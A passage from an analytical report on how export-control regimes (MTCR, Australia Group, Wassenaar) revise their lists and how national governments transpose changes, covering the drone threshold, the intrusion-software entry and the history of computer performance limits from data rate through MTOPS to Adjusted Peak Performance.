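American officials argued that refusing exports could pass orders to competitors. Press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates, neither of them a partner, as exporters of Category I drones. The officials also argued that the drones are used mostly for surveillance and commercial work. RAND, an American research institute, had played down the risk that a buyer would turn them into cruise missiles.

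Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, objected to the precedent. Armies increasingly use ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, so if conventional use justified relaxing the rule for drones, partners could later make the same argument for those missiles. Other observers have warned that a government or armed group could use drones to spread chemical or biological agents. A speed limit offers little protection against that because spraying does not require a fast aircraft.

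The United States changed how it treats the entry, but the text of the entry stayed the same. Two partners can now agree that an aircraft belongs to Category I and still make different decisions on whether to license its export. The regime has therefore lost some of the common practice that the text was meant to produce.

### The Australia Group's procedure

When Evans wrote in 2014, the Australia Group had no standing body of technical experts. It called on advisers for particular subjects, such as synthetic biology in 2008. It received between zero and almost a dozen proposals a year. For chemicals, members preferred to let the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, change that treaty's lists first. Members acted first when timing mattered and the parties could not agree.

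The Australia Group has since set up a permanent technical body, the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting, where national specialists exchange information (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Licensing and policy officials decide on list changes by consensus in a separate Implementation Meeting, usually without needing the Plenary's approval.

Members also usually meet once between plenaries, and they have sometimes adopted list changes in that period by a silence procedure, under which a text passes if no member objects by a set date. In one such case, members approved recommendations from a February meeting, including new names for certain bacteria and toxins, without waiting for the June Plenary (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). Every member keeps its veto under a silence procedure, but an undecided delegation lets a proposal through by doing nothing,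 whereas at Wassenaar it would hold the proposal back.

The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) probably contains another change of this kind. It is dated 27 March, between the January meeting in Prague and the June Plenary in Paris (Australia Group, 2026). One virus in the November 2023 edition, lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which mice carry, is no longer on the list. In 2022 members removed cholera toxin and added four marine toxins, but kept the bacterium that causes cholera.

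Brockmann considers the Australia Group the most consistent of the four regimes at agreeing on list changes. It is also the only one without Russia. Outside observers still complain that it is slow to control emerging technologies. They blame the consensus rule, a lack of high-level political support and the limit of two meetings a year. Brockmann adds that some delay is deliberate, because the technical characteristics that could define an entry are still changing and states do not want to obstruct research.

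### A control on a bacterium found everywhere

The Australia Group lists *Clostridium tetani*, the bacterium that causes tetanus, even though it lives in soil around the world and no export control could keep it from a determined buyer. A footnote to the list calls the organism "ubiquitous" but "worthy of special caution", because past biological weapons programmes acquired it. Evans quoted the footnote in 2014, and it remains in the 2026 edition.

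The entry covers isolated live cultures but not vaccines, so a potted plant that carries the bacterium needs no licence. Evans says the purpose is monitoring, since an order for a purified culture may reveal something about the buyer, even if the buyer could have found the organism elsewhere. But members have put the bacterium on a separate Warning List rather than among the 22 main bacterial entries, which suggests that they consider it a lesser concern.

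Elsewhere in the same document, members have reduced the burden on ordinary users by narrowing entries. For *Clostridium perfringens*, they control only the strains that make one toxin, so laboratories can freely exchange other strains for food testing. They control botulinum toxin but exempt authorised medical products that contain it.

### Why these regimes remove less than Wassenaar

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Australia Group | Wassenaar, for comparison |
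|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who prepares changes** | Technical Experts Group, at the Consultative Group's request | Technical experts' meetings | Technical experts advise; the Implementation Meeting decides | Experts Group |
| **How often** | As needed | At the yearly Plenary, with extra sessions if a partner hosts one | At the yearly Plenary and usually once in between | Fixed yearly cycle |
| **Proposals** | About 120 in the 2010–2013 review | A few to a dozen a year | None to almost a dozen a year | About 60 a year |
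| **Time limit on a proposal** | None reported | Two years | None reported | Three years |
| **Attitude to removal** | Keep the lists "non-proliferation proof" | Strong resistance to loosening Category I | Past interest from weapons programmes can justify a listing | Removal possible if an item fails one criterion |

The proposal figures for the missile regime, the Australia Group and Wassenaar come from Evans and may be out of date.

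The regimes remove items at different rates partly because they have different aims. Many Wassenaar members sell advanced conventional weapons and want to monitor that trade, while the nuclear group exists to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Items on the Wassenaar list also tend to lose military value as opponents acquire something better. A government building its first nuclear weapon doesn't need to match an opponent's technology, so a centrifuge design several decades old may be good enough.

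Whether an item is removed also depends on why it was listed. Under Wassenaar's criteria, foreign availability is a reason to remove an item. The Australia Group controls some widely produced chemicals because weapons programmes sought them, or members suspect they did. That history does not change even if production spreads to every industrial country, so the reason for listing the chemical remains.

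The main argument for caution is that wrongly removing an entry is harder to remedy than wrongly keeping one. A government can still approve harmless sales of an item that is listed unnecessarily. If a necessary entry is removed, however, the government cannot recall goods already sold, and restoring the control takes a new consensus. These lists are also fairly narrow, so keeping a doubtful entry usually does little harm.

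Critics answer that the controls do real harm and may add almost no security. Evans accepts that licensing items that are widely available outside the regimes can hurt a country's industry with little if any benefit. The controls also draw political objections. Some states outside the group see controls on chemicals not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules as a breach of the treaty's promise not to hamper peaceful trade. Evans cites a count by the researcher Alexander Kelle, in which 24 of the 63 chemicals on the group's precursor list did not appear in those schedules. China has taken up the wider complaint in three UN General Assembly resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology.

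An item removed from a list may still need an export licence. Between 2002 and 2004 all three regimes adopted "catch-all" controls, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be going to a weapons programme. These controls weaken the case for keeping every old entry, but they work only when the exporter or the government has reason to be suspicious. A listed item needs a licence even when nobody suspects the buyer, and the application may be the first sign that something is wrong.

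Caution seems easier to defend for the tetanus bacterium than for the missile regime's drone threshold. Listing the bacterium imposes little burden and can still expose a suspicious order. The drone threshold blocked sales valuable enough that the United States, a founder of the regime, stopped applying it as written.

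## How an agreed change becomes national law, and how long it takes

A change adopted by a regime does not apply to exporters until their own government writes it into law, a step known as transposition. Wassenaar sets no deadline for this. Members are supposed to act "as soon as possible after approval", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016). Most changes take roughly eight months to a year to become law. Britain once took less than six months, and the United States took more than four years to correct a single faulty entry.

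### The European Union

The EU has one dual-use list for all its member states, Annex I to the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. Amending a regulation normally takes a full legislative procedure in the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. Article 17 of this one lets the Commission rewrite the annex itself, through a "delegated regulation":

1. The Commission consults experts whom each member state designates.
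2. It adopts the new text, usually in September or October.
3. Parliament and the Council have two months in which to object.
4. If neither objects, the Official Journal publishes the text and it takes effect the next day.

The 2025 update, published as the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), is "directly applicable in all Member States", so no national parliament votes on it.

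The Commission's power to do this ran for five years from September 2021, and it had to report on its use of the power before asking for five more. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated about seven months after the regulation's deadline for it, lists six updates of the control list up to December 2025. Each was published 63 to 91 days after adoption. The report also lists an act that excluded Russia from the EU's general export authorisations, which are standing permissions for certain goods and destinations. The Commission skipped the two-month wait for that act, adopting it on 3 May 2022 and publishing it the next day.

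Scrutiny by Parliament and the Council accounts for a small part of the delay in the EU. Wassenaar's most recent list in 2024 is dated 5 December. The Commission adopted the matching EU text on 8 September 2025. The University of Liège records that the Official Journal published it on 14 November, and it came into force the next day. About four-fifths of the 345 days between the Wassenaar date and entry into force had passed before Parliament and the Council received the text to scrutinise. In that time the Commission has to consult the national experts, merge the texts of several regimes, and produce an annex of about 250 pages in every official EU language.

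Merging the regimes' texts into one yearly act delays some changes much more than others. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists as its sources the Wassenaar list of December 2024, the nuclear group's guidelines of July 2024 and the missile regime's annex of 14 March 2024. The missile change therefore took 20 months to reach EU law. It seems to have clarified the carbon content of a type of high-strength steel, replacing "very low" with no more than 0.03 per cent by weight, so the delay probably did no harm. A more important change adopted in the same month would have taken just as long, unless the Commission had made a separate act for it.

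### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own copy of an older EU regulation, and the copy's first annex is now Great Britain's main dual-use list. A minister amends it by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament can reject but does not normally rewrite.

An agreed change can become national law quickly. In the UK, the Secretary of State signed *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) on 28 April and laid them before Parliament the next day, and they took effect on 20 May. The UK government's accompanying notice, *NTE 2025/13* (2025), describes the contents as "routine technical updates" and does not say which Plenary they came from. But most of the Wassenaar entries it lists also appear in the EU's summary of the December 2024 changes, so Great Britain seems to have brought them into force about six months before the EU did.

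The two lists differed during those six months. One of the December 2024 changes added ultrasonic atomisation, a way of making fine metal powder, to the processes named in the entry on special alloys. If Britain adopted that addition in May, as the entry numbers suggest, a British producer of such powder needed an export licence from that month, while a German competitor did not need one until November. Exporters in Belfast and Glasgow also worked from different lists, because EU dual-use rules still apply to exports from Northern Ireland.

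Britain was much slower the following year. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced on 23 October that regulations carrying the 2025 changes were coming. An updated version, reposted as Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), reports that the government laid them before Parliament on 3 November as SI 2026/1150, due to come into force on 1 December, three days short of a year after the Plenary closed.

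The government has not explained the difference. A likely cause is that the 2026 package goes well beyond changes agreed in the regimes. It also updates controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, moves Haiti and the Central African Republic between embargo schedules, and abolishes an old general licence. When a government puts everything into one instrument, routine corrections have to wait until the most difficult item is ready.

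### The United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security amends the American list by publishing a rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, without a vote in Congress. Most rules that implement Wassenaar changes take effect on the day they are published, and the bureau usually does not ask for public comment on a draft.

The Bureau of Industry and Security still has a lot of drafting to do, because each American entry also states the reasons for control and the exceptions that let some exporters ship without a licence, neither of which is in Wassenaar's text. The rule for the December 2015 changes revised 58 entries and added two. In one case, Wassenaar had moved equipment that converts analogue signals to digital ones from the computer category to electronics, so the bureau had to move the missile-regime control with it, carry over the licence exceptions and correct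 the references in other entries. The same rule restored a note on chipmaking equipment that the previous year's rule had deleted by accident.

For computers, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 adds a step: the President must send Congress a report 60 days before raising the performance level above which computers need a licence for certain countries. Wassenaar agreed to a higher level in December 2009, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the report did not go to Congress until 7 February 2011. The new level therefore could not lawfully apply before April 2011, sixteen months after the Plenary. The 60-day wait accounted for only two of those months, and the rest passed before the administration sent the report. In 2016 the administration sent the report on 1 June, and the bureau published its rule on 20 September, well after the 60 days had ended,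 so the requirement probably caused no delay that year.

The bureau can also split a year's changes and put the urgent ones first. *Export regulations revised to add emerging technologies*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a rule that brought controls on six technologies from the December 2019 Plenary into force on 5 October 2020, including digital forensics tools that bypass a device's access controls. The bureau also split the December 2021 changes. The firm's *Export regulations updated to reflect multilateral regime changes* describes a first rule on 15 August 2022 that covered new controls on two semiconductor materials, chip-design software and a technology for gas turbine engines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) covered the rest, with some provisions effective on 24 February 2023 and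 others on 14 March.

All the changes named from the two early rules add controls. Adding controls first is sensible for a security agency, but a new control can then become law in eight months while a relaxation agreed at the same meeting takes more than a year.

### Adopting the list by reference

A state can avoid most of this work if its law refers to the Wassenaar list instead of reprinting it. The usual example is Israel, whose dual-use export rules refer to the Arrangement's own text even though it is not a member. Where a law refers to whatever edition is current, a change can bind exporters as soon as the Arrangement publishes it, which in 2025 was the day after the Plenary closed. However, domestic officials and companies get no chance to find a fault before the text applies to them, and the state accepts in advance whatever other governments agree.

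### Measured delays

The table measures the time from the Plenary, in early December, to the date the change took legal effect. For the December 2022 changes, it uses the publication date of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The Commission announced the latest EU update on 14 September 2026, as The Brussels Times reported. The update's dates of publication (19 November) and entry into force come from *Check your material master*, a page by the customs software maker AEB.

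| Wassenaar changes agreed | Where | In force | Delay in months | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009, computer limit | US | April 2011 at the earliest | at least 16 | Report to Congress required by statute |
| December 2015 | US | 20 September 2016 | 9.5 | Ordinary; the statutory 60 days ran alongside |
| December 2019, six technologies | US | 5 October 2020 | 10 | Ordinary, urgent items first |
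| December 2021, urgent additions | US | 15 August 2022 | 8 | Ordinary, urgent items first |
| December 2021, remainder | US | 24 February and 14 March 2023 | 14–15 | Ordinary |
| December 2022 | US | 18 October 2023 | 10.5 | Ordinary |
| December 2024 | UK | 20 May 2025 | 5.5 | Ordinary |
| December 2024 | EU | 15 November 2025 | 11.5 | Ordinary, with two months' scrutiny |
| December 2025 | EU | 20 November 2026 | 11.5 | Ordinary, with two months' scrutiny |
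| December 2025 | UK | due 1 December 2026 | 12 | Ordinary |

Excluding the 2009 computer limit, the median is about ten and a half months. The sample is small and incomplete, but the older EU acts are consistent with it. If three of the earlier updates also carried the previous December's changes, as their timing suggests, they took about 13, 12 and 11 months.

Changes from the other regimes can take longer. On 23 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued a single rule implementing decisions from four Australia Group meetings, two in 2023 and two in 2024. The decisions from the June 2023 Plenary took 18 months to implement.

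### From the need for a change to its legal effect

Transposition is only the last stage, after the wait for the March round of proposals and the negotiation itself.

| Stage | Shortest (months) | Typical (months) | Longest (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the March round | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Negotiation up to the Plenary | 9 | 9 or 21 | 33 |
| Transposition | 5.5 | 10.5 | 15 |
| **Total** | **14.5** | **25.5 or 37.5** | **60** |

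A country that transposes the list can make a change law fastest if the proposing government has its proposal ready in March, every other member accepts it that year, and the country transposes it as fast as Britain did in 2025. A country that adopts the list by reference could do it sooner, in about nine months in total.

A typical change takes two years if the proposal passes in its first year and three if members carry it over once. Nobody publishes how many proposals fall into each group, so a single average would be guesswork. The six-month wait assumes that the need for a change is equally likely to arise at any time of year. The count starts only when a government knows it wants a change, and by then the entry may have been out of date for years.

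The total can exceed five years, because a member that has come to regard an agreed text as a mistake can take far longer than 15 months to put it into national law.

### The intrusion-software entry

This happened with "intrusion software". In December 2013 the Plenary added controls aimed at companies that sold governments tools to secretly break into phones and computers. Britain had proposed the controls when researchers were finding such tools on the devices of dissidents and journalists.

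Under the definition, intrusion software must evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal course to carry out outside instructions. The entry controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control intrusion software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop would then have been exporting a controlled item.

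The word "technology" caused much of the trouble. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser and writes a short program to prove that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a computer. The program defeats a protection and runs outside instructions, so it meets the definition of intrusion software. An explanation of how it works is then technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to a browser maker abroad is an export. Publishing the flaw would have avoided the control, because the list exempts information in the public domain. The entry therefore burdened the safer practice, which researchers normally follow, of first reporting a flaw privately so that the maker can repair it before criminals learn of it.

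The EU copied the text into its list, and the change took effect on 31 December 2014. In the United States, the bureau expected objections and published a draft rule for comment on 20 May 2015, which was unusual for a Wassenaar change. The draft was stricter than Wassenaar's text required. It required a licence for every destination except Canada and set a presumption of refusal for products that included previously unknown exploits.

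The rule drew nearly 300 comments. Inside Cybersecurity's *Commerce Dept.'s security bureau finalizes rule covering export controls* describes pushback against its scope and licensing burdens. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Security companies pointed out that their staff investigate attacks from several countries and have to exchange samples of hostile code within hours, while a licence takes weeks. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the country as an export, so two engineers in the same office could have needed a licence to discuss a bug.

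The bureau had caused some of this itself and could have fixed that part with a milder rule. But Wassenaar members had agreed on the definition and the technology control, and a member is not supposed to leave out agreed items. In March 2016 the Commerce Department announced that it would ask Wassenaar to remove the technology control. Members did not reach agreement that year. The American delegation had brought in outside specialists, including Katie Moussouris, who had built programmes through which companies receive reports of flaws in their products.

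In December 2017 the Plenary agreed on a correction that kept the definition and the technology control but exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from that control. The correction also changed the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded certain tools that only deliver authorised software updates.

The drafters had to make this correction through exemptions based on the user's purpose, because adjusting a threshold could not have made it. An exploit written to demonstrate a flaw can be identical to one written to spy on a journalist, so a definition based on technical characteristics will cover both.

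The text already contained the fault when the EU adopted it, and the EU's procedure did not catch it because the Commission consults experts chosen by governments. The United States showed its draft to the people who would have to apply for the licences, and they found the problem within weeks. The delay led to a better entry, but it also meant that for years the United States did not apply a control it had agreed to, although its existing encryption rules already covered some of the same products.

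The delay after 2017 is harder to defend. The bureau published an interim final rule on 21 October 2021, with a new licence exception for legitimate cybersecurity work. The rule was due to take effect after 90 days, but the bureau postponed it to 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry and four years and three months after the correction. The EU had applied the corrected text since December 2018, over three years before the United States, whose draft rule had prompted the correction.

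## Computer performance limits and their repeated revision

Delays in revision matter most for goods that improve quickly, and few controlled goods have improved faster than computers. Since 1969 governments have changed the performance limit for computer exports more than a dozen times and replaced the unit of measurement twice. Some of these changes replaced an outdated number, while others were needed because the measurement no longer distinguished militarily important computers from ordinary ones.

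### Early limits, 1954 to 1991

CoCom's 1954 list covered computers in a single line: "Computors, electronic, other than office calculating machines." Evans takes the text from the British government's published version. The entry set no performance threshold, and until 1969 every digital computer needed a licence.

The 1969 list introduced the first performance figure, the "processing data rate". An exporter whose computer handled fewer than 8 million bits per second could expect a favourable review. The list did not say how to calculate the rate, so companies had to ask the licensing office. CoCom added a nine-page definition in 1985.

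The figure of 8 million stayed in place for sixteen years. By 1978 most requests for exceptions to the CoCom embargo concerned computers, and several members wanted looser limits, but the United States proposed stricter ones. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the Soviets could use even personal computers to target nuclear weapons in Europe. The western European members and Japan replied that buyers could easily get such machines elsewhere. The two sides did not reach a compromise until 1984.

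The resulting 1985 list had several limits, including 28 million bits per second for a computer embedded in other equipment and 2 million for one sold as a complete system. By 1989 the data rate appeared in seventeen places in the entry, with ten different values. In March 1991, as the Soviet bloc fell apart, CoCom raised the limit for complete systems from 6.5 million to 275 million bits per second. Paul Freedenberg, a former under-secretary of commerce, later testified that the size of the increase surprised the industry. The new limit decontrolled personal computers with Intel's 386 chip and many larger business machines.

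Evans sees a change of purpose in these figures. CoCom had based its earlier limits on what the Soviet Union could build for itself. After the Cold War, governments based them on what ordinary shops sold, so the limits had to rise as consumer computers improved.

### A measure invented for export control

In September 1991 CoCom replaced the data rate with composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The data rate did not suit newer designs, such as machines with many processors working at once. CTP took account of the number of processors, the length of the numbers they handled and whether they shared memory, and gave a single figure that a licensing officer could compare with the limit.

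Companies used CTP only for export licensing. Evans calls it "a completely made up metric" and notes that manufacturers had to take extra measurements to find out whether they needed a licence. The computer designer Gordon Bell complained in 1991 that CTP "bears no relationship to a computer or its performance on any program". But a regulator needs a measure that ranks machines roughly by military importance, and CTP could do that without predicting how fast any one program would run.

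Wassenaar inherited CTP from CoCom. The limits in the table come mainly from a chart by Evans. The American dates for 260 and 2,000 MTOPS come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006). The dates for the increase to 28,000 come from *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002), which the same Commerce Department office published under its earlier name, the Bureau of Export Administration.

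| Agreed by CoCom or Wassenaar | Limit (MTOPS) | Use in American law |
|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | 12.5 | |
| Between 1993 and 2000 | 260 | Until 1998 |
| Between 1993 and 2000 | 710 | Apparently skipped |
| Between 1993 and 2000 | 2,000 | From 1998 |
| Between 1993 and 2000 | 6,500 | Until March 2002 |
| December 2000 | 28,000 | From 5 March 2002 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Until April 2006 |

The limit rose about 15,000-fold in eleven years, far more than it needed to keep pace with the technology. If computers doubled in performance every 18 months, a limit that started at 12.5 MTOPS in 1991 would have reached only about 2,000 by 2002. Besides adjusting for faster computers, the states therefore gave up control of whole classes of machine, first personal computers and then office servers.

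Frequent increases also led to mistakes in national rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security admits that when it raised the main American limit, it repeatedly overlooked a related figure of 500 MTOPS in its rules on processing licence applications.

### The separate American limits

The United States also set its own limits, separate from Wassenaar's. An American exporter could ship a listed computer without applying for a licence if its performance fell below the "licence exception" limit for the destination country. These limits are easy to confuse with Wassenaar's because both use MTOPS and some of the numbers are the same.

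*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes a system that began in 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could receive computers of any speed. Tier 2, which included South America and much of Southeast Asia, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Exports to Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, were likely to be refused.

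| Announced | US licence-exception limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Most of the increases came after July 1999, when the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months. The president announced new limits on 3 August 2000, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put them into effect only about ten weeks later, on 13 October. The rule also ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers in Tier 3. Officials had based that distinction on the idea that computers with eight processors were harder to obtain or assemble than those with four, but they no longer believed this.

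The January 2002 increase seems to have been designed around Intel's Itanium chip. According to press reports that McLoughlin and Fergusson cite, it followed the chip's arrival. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

European governments resented the American exceptions. In November 2000 an American company could ship a 20,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in India after notifying the Commerce Department, but a German company needed a licence for the same sale because EU law followed the Wassenaar limit of 6,500 MTOPS. Evans reports that the United States would argue for a low limit in Wassenaar and then exempt its own exporters up to a much higher one. Members of two delegations told Evans of an unpublished understanding that states should not use their licensing procedures in this way.

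### The reports to Congress

Congress slowed the American process. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, State or Energy could then require a licence by objecting within ten days. Raising the 2,000 MTOPS threshold required a report to Congress followed by a 180-day wait. The wait had been cut to 60 days by the time the same kind of report delayed the 2009 increase.

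The exception limit and the notification level could change months apart. In October 2000 the exception limit for Tier 3 rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS, but the new notification level did not take effect until 26 February 2001. By then the government had already announced that notification would end on 20 March for all computers under the exception, so the new level applied for about three weeks.

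Each report had to cover foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the reports weak on military uses and national security. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary of its findings, the administration raised limits because computers were widely available, but did not state which military uses it wanted to prevent at each level. No law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

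The act also required officials to check on computers after delivery. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for machines that were by then too slow to need a licence. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep the computer provisions.

### How far technology moves during a revision

A simple formula shows why a slow revision procedure was a particular problem for computers. If performance doubles every d months, and a revision takes L months from proposal to legal effect, then by the time the new limit applies, performance has grown by a factor of:

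**2^(L/d)**

Evans puts the usual delay for Wassenaar changes in that period at around two years and, in a doctoral thesis, gives the doubling time of computing power as 18 to 24 months. Over a delay L of 24 months, performance grows 2.5-fold if it doubles every 18 months and 2-fold if it doubles every 24. The table gives the growth for other delays, up to the five years that the slowest ordinary revision can take.

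| Delay in months | Growth if performance doubles every 18 months | Growth if it doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 10.1 | 5.7 |

Suppose officials want to exempt ordinary office computers and control anything at least twice as fast. They measure today's office computer, double the figure and propose that as the limit. If the revision takes two years and performance doubles in that time, new office computers will reach the limit the day it takes effect. To get the result they wanted, the officials should have proposed four times today's figure.

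This correction requires a forecast, and the delegates had no reliable one. Evans describes a guessing game, played mostly between the United States and Japan, over how high to set each new limit. If delegates expected performance to double every 24 months and it doubled every 18, their limit would be about a fifth too low after two years. If performance grew more slowly than they expected, they would exempt machines they had meant to control.

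A limit also continues to age after it takes effect, until the next one replaces it. If states revise a limit every year and each revision takes two years, the figures behind a limit are three years old by the time it is replaced. If performance doubles every 18 months, it has grown fourfold by then. The American six-monthly reviews shortened both the delay and the interval between revisions, but the criticism from Congress's auditors shows that officials explained less about what the limit was supposed to protect as they raised it faster.

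### Clusters of ordinary computers

Even a perfectly timed limit works only if buyers cannot get the same performance by connecting less powerful computers. In 1994 NASA asked for a computer that could perform a billion calculations a second for less than $50,000. Donald Becker and Thomas Sterling responded by connecting 16 ordinary computers with standard network equipment. Others copied their design, known as a Beowulf cluster, because it provided supercomputing at a tenth to a third of the usual price.

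Buyers can easily avoid a limit on individual machines by connecting several in a cluster. On paper, five computers of 6,500 MTOPS each add up to 32,500, above the 28,000 limit that Wassenaar agreed in 2000. No single purchase exceeds the limit, and the buyer can add more computers later. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 most new desktop computers had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

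Clusters work much better on problems that split into independent parts, because computers that have to exchange data constantly spend much of their time waiting for one another. At first, programmers also needed specialised skills to use a cluster. This led some American officials and advisers to suggest controlling the software instead of the hardware. Wassenaar moved in that direction in 2002, when it raised the hardware limit to 190,000 MTOPS but kept controls on the software and know-how for building computers above 28,000 MTOPS.

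Evans doubts this could work for long. The US Department of Energy offered free cluster software on its website, and by the early 2000s free programs such as OpenMosix let more ordinary software run on linked machines. High-speed connections at the top of the market were a more promising target because their makers kept the designs secret and customers needed the makers' help to use them, but ordinary network equipment was cheap and available in many countries.

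### A floor and a ceiling

The drift formula gives how fast a limit goes out of date, but not where to set it. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart addressed that question in *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the study concluded that advances in computing and their worldwide spread had made MTOPS a poor basis for control. For the short term, it recommended finding a lower and an upper bound for the limit.

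A useful limit on computer performance has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound, or floor, is the performance of the best computers that governments can no longer control, because too many suppliers sell them or buyers can easily assemble them. A limit below the floor burdens exporters without keeping determined buyers from getting these computers. The upper bound, or ceiling, is the performance that important military applications need. A limit above the ceiling lets buyers have machines good enough for the work the control is meant to prevent.

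The performance of computers that governments cannot effectively control rises with the market, while the performance needed for a given military task stays roughly the same. If the task requires four times the performance of those computers, and their speed doubles every 18 months, they will be able to perform it in three years. After that, no limit can restrict access to the computing power the task requires. Governments can then look for more demanding military tasks that still justify a higher limit, or give up the control.

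Some military work could already be done on computers too widely available to control. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the performance of later mass-produced Pentium processors. By the time McLoughlin and Fergusson wrote, no computer limit could have kept a country from matching the Cray's performance.

Performance limits are hard to set for computers that could be used in nuclear weapons work. Scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, so in one sense nuclear weapons don't require a computer. But more computing power helps a weapons laboratory make smaller and more efficient warheads. Simulated explosions also depend on data from real tests, which few countries have. The same computer may therefore be much more useful to a country that has tested nuclear weapons than to one that has not.

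The method at least requires officials to explain the limit they choose by stating which machines they cannot control and which military tasks they want to hinder. The machines set the floor for the limit and the tasks set the ceiling. The American reports to Congress gave some evidence for the floor but very little for the ceiling, so they could justify raising a limit but not the particular level chosen.

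### Industry and its critics

Computer companies argued that the controls cost them sales without keeping computers from anyone. Licence applications could take from three months to several years, and some American licences required guards to watch the exported machine. When the United States delayed the sale of a Cray supercomputer to India, India built its own. American industry lost the sale and faced a new foreign competitor, which American security agencies could not control. The companies also said that export profits paid for research, on which the armed forces increasingly relied.

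McLoughlin and Fergusson found the commercial argument weaker in China's case than companies suggested. In 2004 China bought about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components, and all licence applications for computer equipment, software and know-how for China totalled $35 million. But these figures date from after the limits were raised sharply, so they do not show what the stricter controls of the 1990s had cost.

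Those who wanted to keep the controls pointed to buyers who had evaded them. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Russia refused to return them, but after two years of negotiation agreed to move them to a commercial centre in the same city. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha without an export licence, and the computer went back to the United States that November. Arzamas-16 evidently still thought complete machines from an established maker were worth the effort of obtaining them.

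Supporters of the controls said these cases showed that the machines mattered to weapons programmes, while critics took them as proof that a licence requirement could not keep the machines away. Some supporters thought MTOPS, though a poor measure, was better than nothing because it gave every government and company a common standard. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, concluded in 2001 that neither MTOPS nor any other single measure was adequate and called for an end to controls on computer hardware.

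The General Accounting Office collected ten alternatives, including counting processors, tracking exported machines remotely and tying the limit to a common benchmark. Using a benchmark might have kept the limit current without a new negotiation each time. But nobody had tested whether the alternatives would work, and most did not address computer clusters.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 Wassenaar accepted a joint US-Japanese proposal to replace CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, CTP had two main faults by then. It counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors used for sound and video, and so could overstate their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also did not distinguish groups of ordinary processors from vector computers, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers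 at once and are especially useful for some military work.

APP counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, which scientists use when they need high precision. To work it out, an exporter takes three steps:

1. Find the highest number of 64-bit additions and multiplications that each processor can perform in a second, in trillions (teraflops).
2. Multiply the result by 0.9 for a vector processor and by 0.3 for any other kind.
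3. Add the results for all the processors in the computer.

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …, where R is a processor's peak speed and W is its weight. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). The 0.3 weight is a rough average of how ordinary computers performed relative to vector machines over a range of applications.

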